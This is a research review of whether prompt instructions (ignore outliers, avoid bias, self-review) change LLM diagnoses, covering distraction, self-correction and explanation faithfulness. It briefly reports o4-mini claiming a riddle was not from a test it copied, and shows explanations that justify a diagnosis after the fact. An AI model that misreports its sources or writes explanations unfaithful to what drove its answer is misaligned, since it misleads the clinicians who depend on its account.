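### One stray sentence in an arithmetic problem

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that later medical studies adapted. The researchers took 100 school arithmetic problems that a language model could solve and added to each a sentence that didn't affect the answer. In a problem about a girl's tickets for fairground rides, for example, they added that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. They tested two OpenAI models from 2022 on 4,000 such variants, with and without the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions."

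With one worked example in the prompt, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with a stray sentence. The instruction raised this to 77.8%, recovering about a quarter of the lost accuracy, and it recovered about the same share for text-davinci-003. The instruction came after another sentence, "Solve grade school math problems", which made no significant difference on its own, so the gain didn't come simply from having more text in the prompt.

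The averages don't show how fragile individual answers were. Shi and colleagues also counted how many of the 100 problems code-davinci-002 solved no matter which irrelevant sentence they added. The instruction raised this count from 6 to 15, so the model still got at least one version of each of the other 85 wrong. Taking the majority vote of 20 answers helped more than the instruction, bringing average accuracy to 88.1% without it, but this requires running the model 20 times.

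Stray sentences were harder to disregard when they were on topic. Without the instruction, code-davinci-002 solved 63.1% of problems with an on-topic stray sentence and 80.7% with an off-topic one. The size of the number in the stray sentence mattered less. Accuracy was 70.2% when it was similar to the numbers in the problem and 74.6% when it was much larger or smaller.

### A parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers

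Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, applied the design to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They had GPT-4o write sentences that used a medical term as a joke or attributed a medical detail to someone other than the patient. In one question, a drowsy man smells of alcohol, and his aunt mentions a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar, citing the candy.

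Accuracy fell by up to 17.9%. The average drop was about 4% for proprietary models and about 11% for general open models. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information had no significant effect (p = 0.341), though this doesn't rule out a small benefit, since a p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect.

Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) report the size of the effect in *EXCISE* for three open models with 8 billion parameters. They also made the stray sentences harder to ignore. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, wrote eight candidate sentences for each wrong answer, and they kept the one that pushed it hardest towards a wrong answer. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the questions and found none in which the added sentence changed the correct answer. The table compares the results with those from arithmetic.

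| Study and model | No stray sentence | Stray sentence | Stray sentence and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, code-davinci-002 | 95.0% | 72.4% | 77.8% |
| Shi and colleagues, text-davinci-003 | 80.0% | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Hong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7% | 40.7% | 40.5% |
| Hong and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 63.4% | 33.7% | 33.2% |
| Hong and colleagues, Llama-3-Meerkat-8B | 63.0% | 37.7% | 37.6% |

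The instruction did not help in the three medical comparisons. It changed the accuracy of the same three models by between −1.1 and +0.5 points on the milder sentences from Vishwanath and colleagues.

The instruction recovered a quarter of the loss in arithmetic but none of it here. This may be because each medical sentence points to a particular wrong answer, while a stray distance in kilometres doesn't. It may also be because the 8B models had to answer at once with a letter, whereas the arithmetic models wrote out their steps. But writing more doesn't reliably help. When Hong and colleagues had the models identify irrelevant details before reasoning, accuracy on the hard questions was 0.7 to 5.5 points lower than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They did not test the instruction on large proprietary models, which may follow it better.

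The models followed irrelevant sentences even when they held information that could have identified them as irrelevant. In one question, the added sentence said that an aunt's parrot had teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it called the parrot a red herring but still used it as a clue. Hong and colleagues also compared the models' internal representation of each sentence with that of the rest of the case. In 78% to 93% of the questions where the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, that sentence fitted the rest of the case worst.

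Another experiment by Hong and colleagues distinguishes ignoring a hint from avoiding it. They switched off selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one piece of text to another. Averaged over four models, this raised accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong answer, but lowered it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence pointed to the correct answer. With those heads off, the models were avoiding whatever answer the sentence suggested. When they instead blocked all attention to the sentence, accuracy was about 65% in both cases, as expected if the sentence has no influence.

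An instruction about outliers could produce the same kind of avoidance. If a typing error makes a patient's D-dimer impossibly high, a model that ignores the value judges the patient by the other features, whereas a model that avoids it leans towards "no clot" because a high D-dimer suggests a clot. Nine in ten patients in the thrombosis table have no clot, so avoidance would usually give the right answer and look like compliance. Distinguishing the two therefore requires some outliers that point towards health and some that point towards disease.

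### Leaving race and age out of a decision

The stray sentences were designed to be irrelevant. An attribute such as age is more like a column in a clinical table, because every person has a value for it and the model might reasonably use it.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues asked Claude 2.0, an early Anthropic model, 70 yes/no questions about decisions such as loans and job offers. They varied only the person's age, gender and race, which produced 9,450 prompts. Without any instruction, Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60.

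In one instruction, Tamkin and colleagues told the model that the system had included the full profile because of a technical quirk. They added: "The decision must be made as though no protected characteristics had been revealed." They also asked the model to imagine a version of the profile with those characteristics removed. They measured discrimination on a log-odds scale where 0 means no difference between groups. With this instruction, the average score was about 0.15, equivalent to raising the chance of a favourable answer from 50% to about 54%. The decisions still had a correlation of about 92% with the original ones, so the model hadn't reduced discrimination merely by giving everyone the same answer.

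This is the best result for a written instruction among these studies, but rewriting the questions in a different style, with no instruction to disregard anything, changed the discrimination score by a similar amount. For example, a bulleted list produced less bias than emotional wording. If adding a sentence about outliers changes some diagnoses, part of the change could therefore come from the change in wording rather than the instruction. Comparing the results with those for an irrelevant sentence of similar length would help to isolate the instruction's effect.

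Later work found the effect to be fragile. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four anti-bias instructions, including one from Tamkin and colleagues, on models screening real CVs. They changed the names to signal race and gender, and measured the difference in interview rates between groups. With short prompts, the difference was below 2 percentage points for four open models. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the difference reached 11 points for Mistral Small 24B, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed differences of 6 to 9 points in the same direction when answering only yes or no.

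Every condition included the anti-bias instructions, so the experiment measures the bias that remained, not how much the instructions removed. Part of the increase may also come from the change in acceptance rate. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the short prompt and 40% with the realistic one, and a small preference changes more decisions when more candidates are near the borderline. On a log-odds scale, a preference worth 2 points at the higher rate would be worth about 4 at the lower one, which leaves most of the rise to 11 points unexplained.

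Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. The difference disappeared when the three proprietary models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, but it returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that condition because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.) Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's language about diversity caused the difference, but deleting that language had little effect. A clinical team could see similarly unpredictable effects if it tested an outlier instruction on a patient's row alone and then added percentiles, solved cases and a list of rules to the prompt.

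Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender worked more reliably than the instructions, keeping the difference below 2.5 points. But editing requires access to the model's internals, and it removes an attribute's influence for everyone, whereas an outlier instruction should affect only patients with doubtful values.

### Rules about the reasoning itself

The instruction "Do not rely on outliers" applies to how the model reaches its answer as well as to the answer itself. Reasoning models write a long working text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they reply, so one can at least check whether the trace follows instructions.

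*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense. Each question came with a rule that a program can check, such as writing in Chinese, using only capital letters, avoiding commas or staying under a word limit. The same rules were applied either to the reasoning trace or to the reasoning in the visible reply. On average, the models followed 57.3% of the rules in the reply and 15.6% in the trace. The best score for the trace was 25%, from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

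The results depended heavily on the rule. DeepSeek-R1 always wrote its trace in the requested language, but none of the six models ever wrote it entirely in capitals or in JSON, a structured data format. Capitals may be unnatural for a model trained to reason in ordinary prose, whereas disregarding a haemoglobin value does not require an unusual style. The 15.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would follow an outlier instruction. The finding that a compliant reply does not imply a compliant trace applies better to such instructions.

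Compliance also tended to be lower on the question sets where a model got fewer answers right, even after the researchers accounted for trace length. The correlation between compliance and accuracy averaged 0.78, though each model had only five question sets. If the same holds for diagnosis, models would be least likely to follow an instruction on difficult tables. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of compliant reasoning raised its compliance score from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%.

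*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) similarly found that, on mathematics problems, longer reasoning and training aimed at reasoning often made models worse at following users' constraints. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) manually reviewed all 541 prompts in one instruction-following benchmark and over 1,000 in another, and found that reasoning sometimes helped models meet a constraint and sometimes hurt. Switching on a model's reasoning mode could therefore make an outlier instruction work better or worse.

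Kwon and colleagues left out Claude and OpenAI's o-series models because, as of October 2025, their interfaces did not provide the traces. Researchers who use such models for diagnosis can't check the traces either, so they have to judge from the predictions whether the model followed the instructions.

### Laboratory results with the normal range beside them

Unlike these experiments, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used patients' laboratory results, from 2,400 hospital patients who had one of four abdominal conditions. Privacy rules kept the researchers from sending the records to companies such as OpenAI, so they tested Meta's Llama 2 and models derived from it, all now long out of date.

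The three models in the study had to classify each test result as low, normal or high, given its reference range (the interval of normal values). They did badly, even though the task requires only comparing numbers.

| Model | Low results classified correctly | High results classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

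Picking one of the three labels at random would get 33% right. A model that fails this test is unlikely to apply an instruction about extreme values correctly.

The models were also unreliable at following instructions. When they had to request examinations and tests in a set format, they made an error every two to four patients. Their accuracy also changed with small differences in wording that should not affect the diagnosis. Replacing "final diagnosis" with "primary diagnosis" raised Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by 8.7 points, and replacing it with "main diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on gallbladder inflammation by 10.6 points. If an instruction about outliers changed accuracy by only a few points, that would be hard to distinguish from these wording effects.

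Hager and colleagues found that giving the models only the abnormal laboratory results reduced some of their problems. This is nearly the opposite of ignoring outliers, because it keeps the extreme values and drops the ordinary ones. This approach makes sense if most of the extreme values are real, as they often are in patients ill enough to come to an emergency department.

Current models are probably much better at comparing a number with a range, although Zhu and colleagues still found misread values. The newer evidence doesn't settle whether models also follow an instruction about that number. Vishwanath and colleagues found that stronger models resist distraction better on exam questions, but their results don't show that the instruction helps. Repeating the reference-range test on the model and table in question would take an afternoon and is worth doing before testing any outlier instruction.

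### Does naming an outlier draw attention to it?

Telling a model to ignore outliers might make it pay more attention to them, just as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) describes how mentioning a topic in a chatbot's prompt makes the model more likely to bring it up, even if the prompt forbids it. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested this by adding different kinds of text after an instruction not to mention something. The forbidden concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction, and the effect grew when the text that followed was longer or rich in meaning. Repetitive text helped the models suppress the concept. If this carries over to clinical prompts, an instruction might work less well before thirty patient records than after them.

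*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found less reason for concern when it measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal states. Recovery was easiest when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, somewhat harder when it told the model to suppress the concept, and much harder when it did not contain the concept. Some attention heads responded more strongly to instructions to suppress a concept than to plain mention of it, but the models as a whole did not do so consistently.

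These findings are compatible. A forbidden topic is more accessible than one the prompt never mentions, but it may still be less accessible than one the prompt mentions without forbidding. A haemoglobin of 1350 is already in the patient's row, so an instruction to ignore it need not make it more prominent.

The risk may be greater for patients who have no outliers. Shao and colleagues include "Remember there are some outliers in the data" in a diagnosis prompt, which could lead a model to look for odd values in an ordinary row and discount good evidence. The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. When Hong and colleagues added to ordinary exam questions the instruction to ignore irrelevant details, accuracy rose slightly in each case, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. But exam questions contain few numbers that look like errors, so the check is worth repeating on patient rows without outliers.

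### An odd number is harder to ignore than an odd sentence

A remark about a parrot is irrelevant to every patient and easy to recognise as such. But a model has to detect an outlier before it can disregard it, and if the value is correct, as the platelet count of 2300 may be, it can be essential to the diagnosis.

An outlier is also on topic, because it describes the right patient in a column that the model has good reason to use. In the arithmetic tests of Shi and colleagues, on-topic sentences were harder to disregard. But numbers far outside the range of the problem were slightly easier to disregard, so an absurd value may cause less trouble than a merely high one. Code can already catch absurd values, so help matters most with the merely high ones.

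A model that stopped using haemoglobin altogether would appear to comply, but it would lose useful information about the other 314 patients in the thrombosis table. The correlation reported by Tamkin and colleagues gives a rough check on whether the model's other judgements stayed the same after the instruction. The equivalent check for outliers is whether diagnoses stay the same for patients with ordinary values.

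Their wording may transfer too. "Decide as though this patient's haemoglobin had not been measured" identifies the value and describes what the model should do without it, while "Ignore outliers" does neither. But someone has to find the doubtful value before writing the specific instruction, and deleting it from the prompt is then simpler and more certain to work. The general instruction would be most useful for outliers that nobody has found, but the evidence for it is weakest in those cases.

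These experiments reveal even less about "do not overfit", because that instruction doesn't identify anything to leave out. The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who replaced the single worked example in the prompt with four. code-davinci-002 then did better on ordinary arithmetic problems but slightly worse on longer problems containing an irrelevant sentence, which they attribute to overfitting to the examples. The instruction to ignore irrelevant information also helped less with four examples, raising accuracy on those longer problems by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.2 with one example. Clinical prompts often contain several solved cases, so a written constraint may help just as little there.

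## Does a second look bring the output closer to the instruction?

If a model fails to follow the instruction "do not rely on outliers", an obvious remedy is to have it check its work. In a reflection loop, the model reviews earlier outputs or errors and revises its answer or its rules. The mistakes it can correct depend on the new information it receives between the first attempt and the second.

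Sometimes the model rereads its own answer alongside the same patient data, without any new information. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction*. It can only catch mistakes the model can already detect, such as a rule that plainly breaks a limit in the prompt.

A loop can also give the model the true diagnoses of patients it got wrong, as RCA does. These diagnoses can show that a rule fails, but not whether the rule is wrong or the patient is unusual. Alternatively, a program or person outside the model can check the output and report, for example, that a rule applies to only one patient. The model can then correct whatever the check covers.

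### Rereading the answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 answer questions, criticise their answers and answer again. After two rounds, every model scored lower on every set of questions. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on school arithmetic, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. The wrong options in the common-sense questions often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems may push it towards one of them.

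These models are old, but one of the experiments is directly relevant to written constraints. In an earlier study, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and reviewing its own draft made it include more of them. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt had not clearly required *all* the words, whereas the review prompt included a question about missing ones. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the words without any review. Adding the review lowered this to 75.1%.

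If the instruction about outliers appears only in the review prompt, the review loop may look useful when the gain comes from stating the instruction. For a fair comparison, the first prompt would need to include the same sentence.

Loops also run the model more times, which helps on its own. On arithmetic, a majority vote over nine separate GPT-3.5 answers scored 88.2%, while a debate between copies of the model that also used nine answers scored 83.0%. To show that the second look itself helps, a clinical loop therefore needs to beat a majority vote with the same number of runs.

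### Medical questions and mouth lesions

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on reviewing their own answers. The models reasoned step by step and chose an answer, then were prompted to act as a critical reviewer and either approve the answer or revise it, up to ten times. The questions came from three sets: MedQA, drawn from American medical exams; HeadQA, drawn from Spanish ones; and PubMedQA, which asks about the abstracts of research papers.

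| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o, before → after | GPT-4o-mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.8% → 88.8% | 74.8% → 76.0% |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.4% → 90.6% | 79.1% → 79.1% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.8% → 69.0% | 71.6% → 69.6% |

The changes are small. GPT-4o got about 13 more answers right on MedQA, two fewer on HeadQA and nine fewer on PubMedQA. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many answers went from right to wrong or the reverse, so the net loss of two on HeadQA could come from two changed answers or from twenty.

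The reviews were also lenient. GPT-4o approved its first answer to more than 85% of the questions in each set, although 29% of its first answers on PubMedQA were wrong. Even if every answer it didn't approve was wrong, it must have approved nearly half of its wrong answers.

In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro photographs and short histories of 300 biopsy-diagnosed mouth lesions. They tested three prompts. With the direct prompt, the model gave the most likely diagnoses straight away, and with the second it reasoned step by step first. With the self-reflection prompt, it gave a provisional diagnosis, criticised it briefly, and then confirmed or revised it. The top diagnosis was right in 49% of cases with the direct prompt, 55% with step-by-step reasoning and 49% with self-reflection.

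Hassanein and colleagues found no significant difference between the prompts, but their test is hard to interpret. A gap of 6 percentage points among 300 patients means that at least 18 were diagnosed correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under the other. The test comparing the direct and step-by-step prompts includes only six such patients, four in one direction and two in the other. That net difference of two would equal 6 percentage points only in a sample of about 33. The p-values are therefore too doubtful to rely on, though the percentages give no sign that self-reflection helped.

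*MSDiagnosis* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which uses Chinese hospital records, reports a more favourable result. Its system has the model list the typical features of each disease it has diagnosed, then delete or revise any diagnosis whose features don't match the record. With GPT-4o-mini, the F1 score for the final diagnosis rose from 28.9 with a single solved example to 34.3 with the full system. But the full system also retrieves similar patients as examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the review.

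### Accurate models have more to lose

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two kinds of change that a net score hides. The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the *harm rate* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the model starts with accuracy A, then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate.

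Llama-3.1-70B had an initial accuracy of 89.3% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong, but accuracy fell by 1.1 points because the model had started with many more right answers than wrong ones. Accuracy would have risen by 6.7 points at the same two rates if it had started at 70%.

On the thrombosis table, a model that matches the majority-class baseline starts at about 90% accuracy, so revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate is more than nine times the harm rate. A model can miss clots and still have high accuracy, so it helps to report both rates separately for patients with and without clots.

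Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, though not every model on every task. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also tried five review instructions on BoolQ with 11 of the models. Average accuracy fell with all five, and fell least with the neutral one. When the wording pushed harder for a change, models replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often than they fixed mistakes. Insisting in a review prompt that the model has probably relied on an outlier could have the same effect.

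Some models gained a lot. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on arithmetic, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong. This gain calls for caution because 17.4% is low for this model on such problems. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that in models with up to about 12 billion parameters, apparent self-correction effects come mostly from answer format. A second attempt can score better because the scoring program can now read it. Clinical teams should therefore count unreadable answers separately before and after the review.

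Weaker models may also make mistakes that are easier to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that strong models' errors are more fundamental.

### Faults that a model can find by rereading

The best evidence for a second look comes from tasks where an answer is much easier to check than to find. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on one such task, a logic puzzle called SAT that asks for a set of true/false values satisfying a list of conditions. A second look raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and on average it removed about two thirds of the models' errors.

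On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Gains were larger on subtasks whose answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65), although other language models rated how easy each subtask was to check.

Written constraints also differ in how easily a model can check them. A model can check "no rule may use a haemoglobin above 250" by reading its rules. It can check "every rule must cover at least ten patients" only if it has the patients in its prompt and counts them correctly. "Do not rely on outliers" sets no explicit limit to check. So a second look is most likely to help with constraints that have explicit limits, which are also the ones that code can check.

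A model that finds a fault still has to judge whether it matters. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 recent models in computer system design, a field far from medicine. Each model chose between designs using a simulator in which the researchers had planted a fault. In half of the 58 problems the fault made the simulator recommend the wrong design, and in the other half it distorted the numbers but left the recommendation correct. Outliers pose a similar problem, since some would change the diagnosis and others wouldn't.

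About a quarter of the responses that correctly named the fault still chose the wrong design. Hwang and colleagues then had the models review their choices and name any fault that mattered. Over 174 choices each, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 errors and introduced 10, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, chose correctly on both versions of a problem in 79 of 87 attempts, much better than most. But it too sometimes rejected a sound recommendation after noticing a fault that didn't affect the recommendation.

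When instructed to inspect the simulator's code, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna both named the fault far more often, but their choices did not consistently improve. A prompt to look for outliers could likewise lead a model to mention many outliers in its explanations without improving its diagnoses.

Reasoning models often review their work without being asked. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight such models wrote after their first candidate answer on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of these later reflections kept the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A long trace full of double-checking is therefore weak evidence that the model would have dropped an outlier it had used, though confirming a right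 answer is not a failure.

### When an outside check reports the fault

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) is perhaps the closest test of whether reflection helps models obey explicit rules. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and the models were told not to copy from existing tests. Three language models judged the questions. The eight models were then told which of their questions had failed, explained the failures, wrote advice for themselves and tried again.

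The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after reflection, but retrying the failed questions without reflection would have raised it to about 41% (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23) if each retry had the same 23% chance of success. Retrying alone also did about as well as two of the three kinds of self-advice.

When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule as the first 85% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that the figure would have been about 75% if the failures had followed only the general mix of violations. In one case, o4-mini used a well-known riddle from the test while stating that the riddle wasn't in the test, and did the same on its second try. The judges agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact figures are uncertain.

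These models were told that a question had failed, but not why. A program that checks diagnostic rules can report the specific fault, such as that rule 7 treats a haemoglobin above 250 as a sign of disease or that rule 12 covers one patient, and the model can rewrite those rules. The program can also reject them, so having the model revise them is worth doing only if the rewritten rule is better than no rule.

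### What a batch of errors teaches

True labels give the model information that it could not get by rereading. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model revised an answer only if it did not match the true label. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions, where rereading without labels had greatly lowered accuracy.

Most of this gain could come from elimination. The questions have five options, and the model had up to two more tries. Picking at random from the remaining options would have brought its score to about 88%. Elimination is even more powerful in a yes/no diagnosis, because telling the model its answer is wrong reveals the right one. A better score on patients whose labels the loop has already used is therefore almost worthless as evidence.

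A loop that revises general rules is more useful, since the rules can apply to new patients. But if it learns only from errors, it receives a distorted sample. Suppose that 5% of records contain outliers, and that the model misdiagnoses 60% of those patients and 20% of the rest. Outliers then make up

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.03 / 0.22 ≈ 14%

of the errors, nearly three times their share of the table. A batch of ten errors has a 77% chance of including at least one outlier, compared with 40% for ten patients drawn at random.

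The distortion grows as the rules improve. If the error rate on ordinary patients falls to 5% and the outliers stay as difficult as before, outliers make up 39% of the errors. The share of mislabelled patients also grows, and with perfect rules the batch would contain only mislabelled patients.

The loop works against the instruction "do not rely on outliers" because it keeps returning the patients the model was told not to build rules on. To comply, the model has to leave some errors on these patients uncorrected, even though its task is to learn from errors.

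Reviewing only the errors also works against "keep the rules general". If the only rule is "a high D-dimer means a clot", every patient in the batch of errors has either a high D-dimer and no clot or a low D-dimer and a clot. A model that looks for patterns in this batch could reverse a sound rule, or add a narrow exception for each patient. The damage would show up in the patients the rule got right, but they aren't in the batch.

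Adding correctly diagnosed patients to each batch helps with both problems. The researcher can also remove records with doubtful values before the loop draws its batch, although this discards some extreme values that are correct.

### Revising against the same patients

A loop can overfit even if every batch is representative. Suppose it produces 20 versions of the rules, all of which would diagnose 80% of new patients correctly. The researcher scores each version on the same 63 patients and keeps the best. Luck alone will make the scores vary by about 5 percentage points either way, and the best of the 20 will score about 89% on average. That is an apparent gain of nine points, even though all 20 versions are equally good.

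The calculation treats the versions as independent. Successive revisions usually share most of their rules, which makes the gain due to chance smaller, but revising them to fix errors on the same patients makes that gain larger. The overfitting comes from the researcher choosing rules that happen to suit these patients, and a sentence against overfitting in the prompt doesn't affect that choice.

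The team can detect the problem with an untouched test set. Before the loop starts, it divides the patients into three groups. It uses the first to find errors, the second to choose between versions, and the third to score the chosen version once. In the example, the score on the third group would fall back to about 80%. If the team revises the rules again after seeing that score, the third group is no longer untouched, and further scores on it will also be too high.

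Zhang trained a classifier to predict which answers were worth revising. With it, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.0% on BoolQ, up from 80.8% for its first answers. Zhang calls such results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the tuning and evaluation examples were separate.

Recording the training and held-out scores at every revision would show when overfitting starts, typically when the training score keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls. The held-out scores should come from the patients used to choose between versions, not from the final test group.

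### Auditing a loop

A team can't tell from scores alone whether a loop brought the rules closer to the written constraints, so it has to track the rules themselves. Before the loop starts, the team should write down what makes a rule forbidden, for example that it covers fewer than ten patients or uses a value outside the range check as a sign for or against the disease. At every revision, the team should then log the full *rule base* (the list of diagnostic rules that the model writes and revises), the patients the model received, and the number of patients each rule covers.

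Each revision yields four counts: the forbidden rules that the model wrote, those it removed, those it missed, and the sound rules it deleted. A sound rule is one that a clinician accepts and that holds up on patients outside the batch. Models often reword rules, so it is safer to match rules by the patients they apply to than by their text, which would make a reworded rule look like one deletion and one new rule.

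Suppose a rule base starts with 6 forbidden rules and 14 sound ones. During one revision, the model removes 3 forbidden rules, writes 2 new forbidden ones and deletes 2 sound ones. Someone who compares only the start and the end sees the number of forbidden rules fall from 6 to 5. They would need the log to see that the model removed half of the original forbidden rules, replaced most of those with new ones and deleted a seventh of the sound rules. The removal and deletion rates correspond to Zhang's recovery and harm rates, but they count rules instead of answers.

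The team should repeat the loop several times with the written constraint and several times without it. If the model removes about 3 of the 6 forbidden rules either way, it is removing them for some other reason, perhaps because they failed on the latest batch.

Runs are easier to compare if they all start from the same rule base, and the team can plant some of the rules itself. A planted rule about one patient's white cells tests whether the model removes narrow rules. "Male patients develop thrombosis", if false in this table, tests whether the model also removes a rule that is general but wrong. A rule based on a rare but genuine extreme value tests whether the model deletes good evidence because it looks like an outlier.

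## Does the explanation show whether the instruction was followed?

If a researcher tells a model not to rely on outliers and the model explains that it set one aside, the explanation doesn't prove that the model followed the instruction. Researchers may still accept it as proof because RCA writes an explanation for every patient, and reading one takes a minute, which is much less work than auditing a rule base over repeated runs.

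An explanation proves that the model followed the instruction only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what determined the prediction. A reader can judge an explanation's *plausibility*, or how convincing it is, from the text alone, but not its faithfulness. A model trained on medical text can write a convincing explanation for almost any diagnosis. An explanation can have either property without the other. A faithful explanation can also accompany a bad diagnosis, as when a model diagnoses a clot because of a mistyped haemoglobin value and gives that value as its reason.

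### The patient with a haemoglobin of 1350

For the patient with a haemoglobin of 1350 and a platelet count of 2300, RCA correctly predicted no thrombosis and labelled both values as outliers. According to its explanation, outlying laboratory values "alone should not be used as the primary basis" for the prediction. That wording still allows the model to use them as a secondary basis or in combination with something else.

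Shao and colleagues write that RCA reduced the weight of the two values, but they report the result only for the unaltered record. At least three different processes could have led to the same diagnosis and explanation.

The model may have left both values out. The patient's D-dimer was 0.89, and when D-dimer is below 1.0, a final rule base for this table predicts a clot only if the patient has three or more moderate risk factors. Without the blood counts, this patient had two, a central catheter and chemotherapy, so "no thrombosis" is a reasonable answer.

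The platelet count may instead have pushed the model towards diagnosing a clot, but not enough to change the answer. One of the solved examples in the prompt describes a high platelet count as a predictor of clots, which could have led the model to use it this way.

Alternatively, the outliers may have pushed the model away from diagnosing a clot. RCA has a separate step for checking its rules, and the prompt for that step warns against a rule that patients with a D-dimer between 0.1 and 0.79 are less likely to have thrombosis if "any numerical feature is an extreme outlier". Shao and colleagues describe the faults listed in that prompt as errors they had identified, so RCA had probably written rules like this one. A model using a similar rule would diagnose no thrombosis because of the typing error. The diagnosis would be correct, but the model would have broken the instruction, and it could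 still write the same explanation.

The remark about outliers is also weaker evidence than it seems that the model followed the instruction, because the prompt already states that the data contain outliers. A model can dismiss a detail and still use it, as Llama-3.1-8B did with the parrot.

### Explaining a diagnosis that is already there

RCA's output format puts the diagnosis before the explanation. A language model writes text in order, so the written explanation cannot have influenced the diagnosis. Shao and colleagues built RCA on two models, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4.1. Neither is a reasoning model, so neither writes a reasoning trace before the diagnosis. The explanation may still be accurate, but the procedure doesn't ensure that it is.

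The solved examples in the prompts teach the model to write explanations that fit a given answer. In the heart disease prompt, a 35-year-old man has a blood pressure of 159, a cholesterol level of 261, diabetes and high triglycerides, and sleeps little more than four hours a night. His label is "no heart disease". The explanation lists his risk factors, notes that "it has been determined that he has no heart disease", and suggests "mitigating factors not mentioned", such as good medical management, though nothing in the record supports this. It doesn't mention his age, which is probably the best reason in the record to expect a healthy heart.

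That example at least states that the label came from elsewhere. The thrombosis prompt is less explicit. One of its two example patients is a 29-year-old man with lymphoma, a central catheter, chemotherapy, a previous catheter and a D-dimer of 0.19. His explanation concludes that the risk is low. The other is a 30-year-old woman with a different type of catheter, chemotherapy, no previous catheter and a D-dimer of 0.1. Her explanation lists her age, D-dimer and medical history as reassuring, then concludes that her risk is "relatively high". Each conclusion matches the patient's label, but either explanation could support the opposite conclusion with little rewriting.

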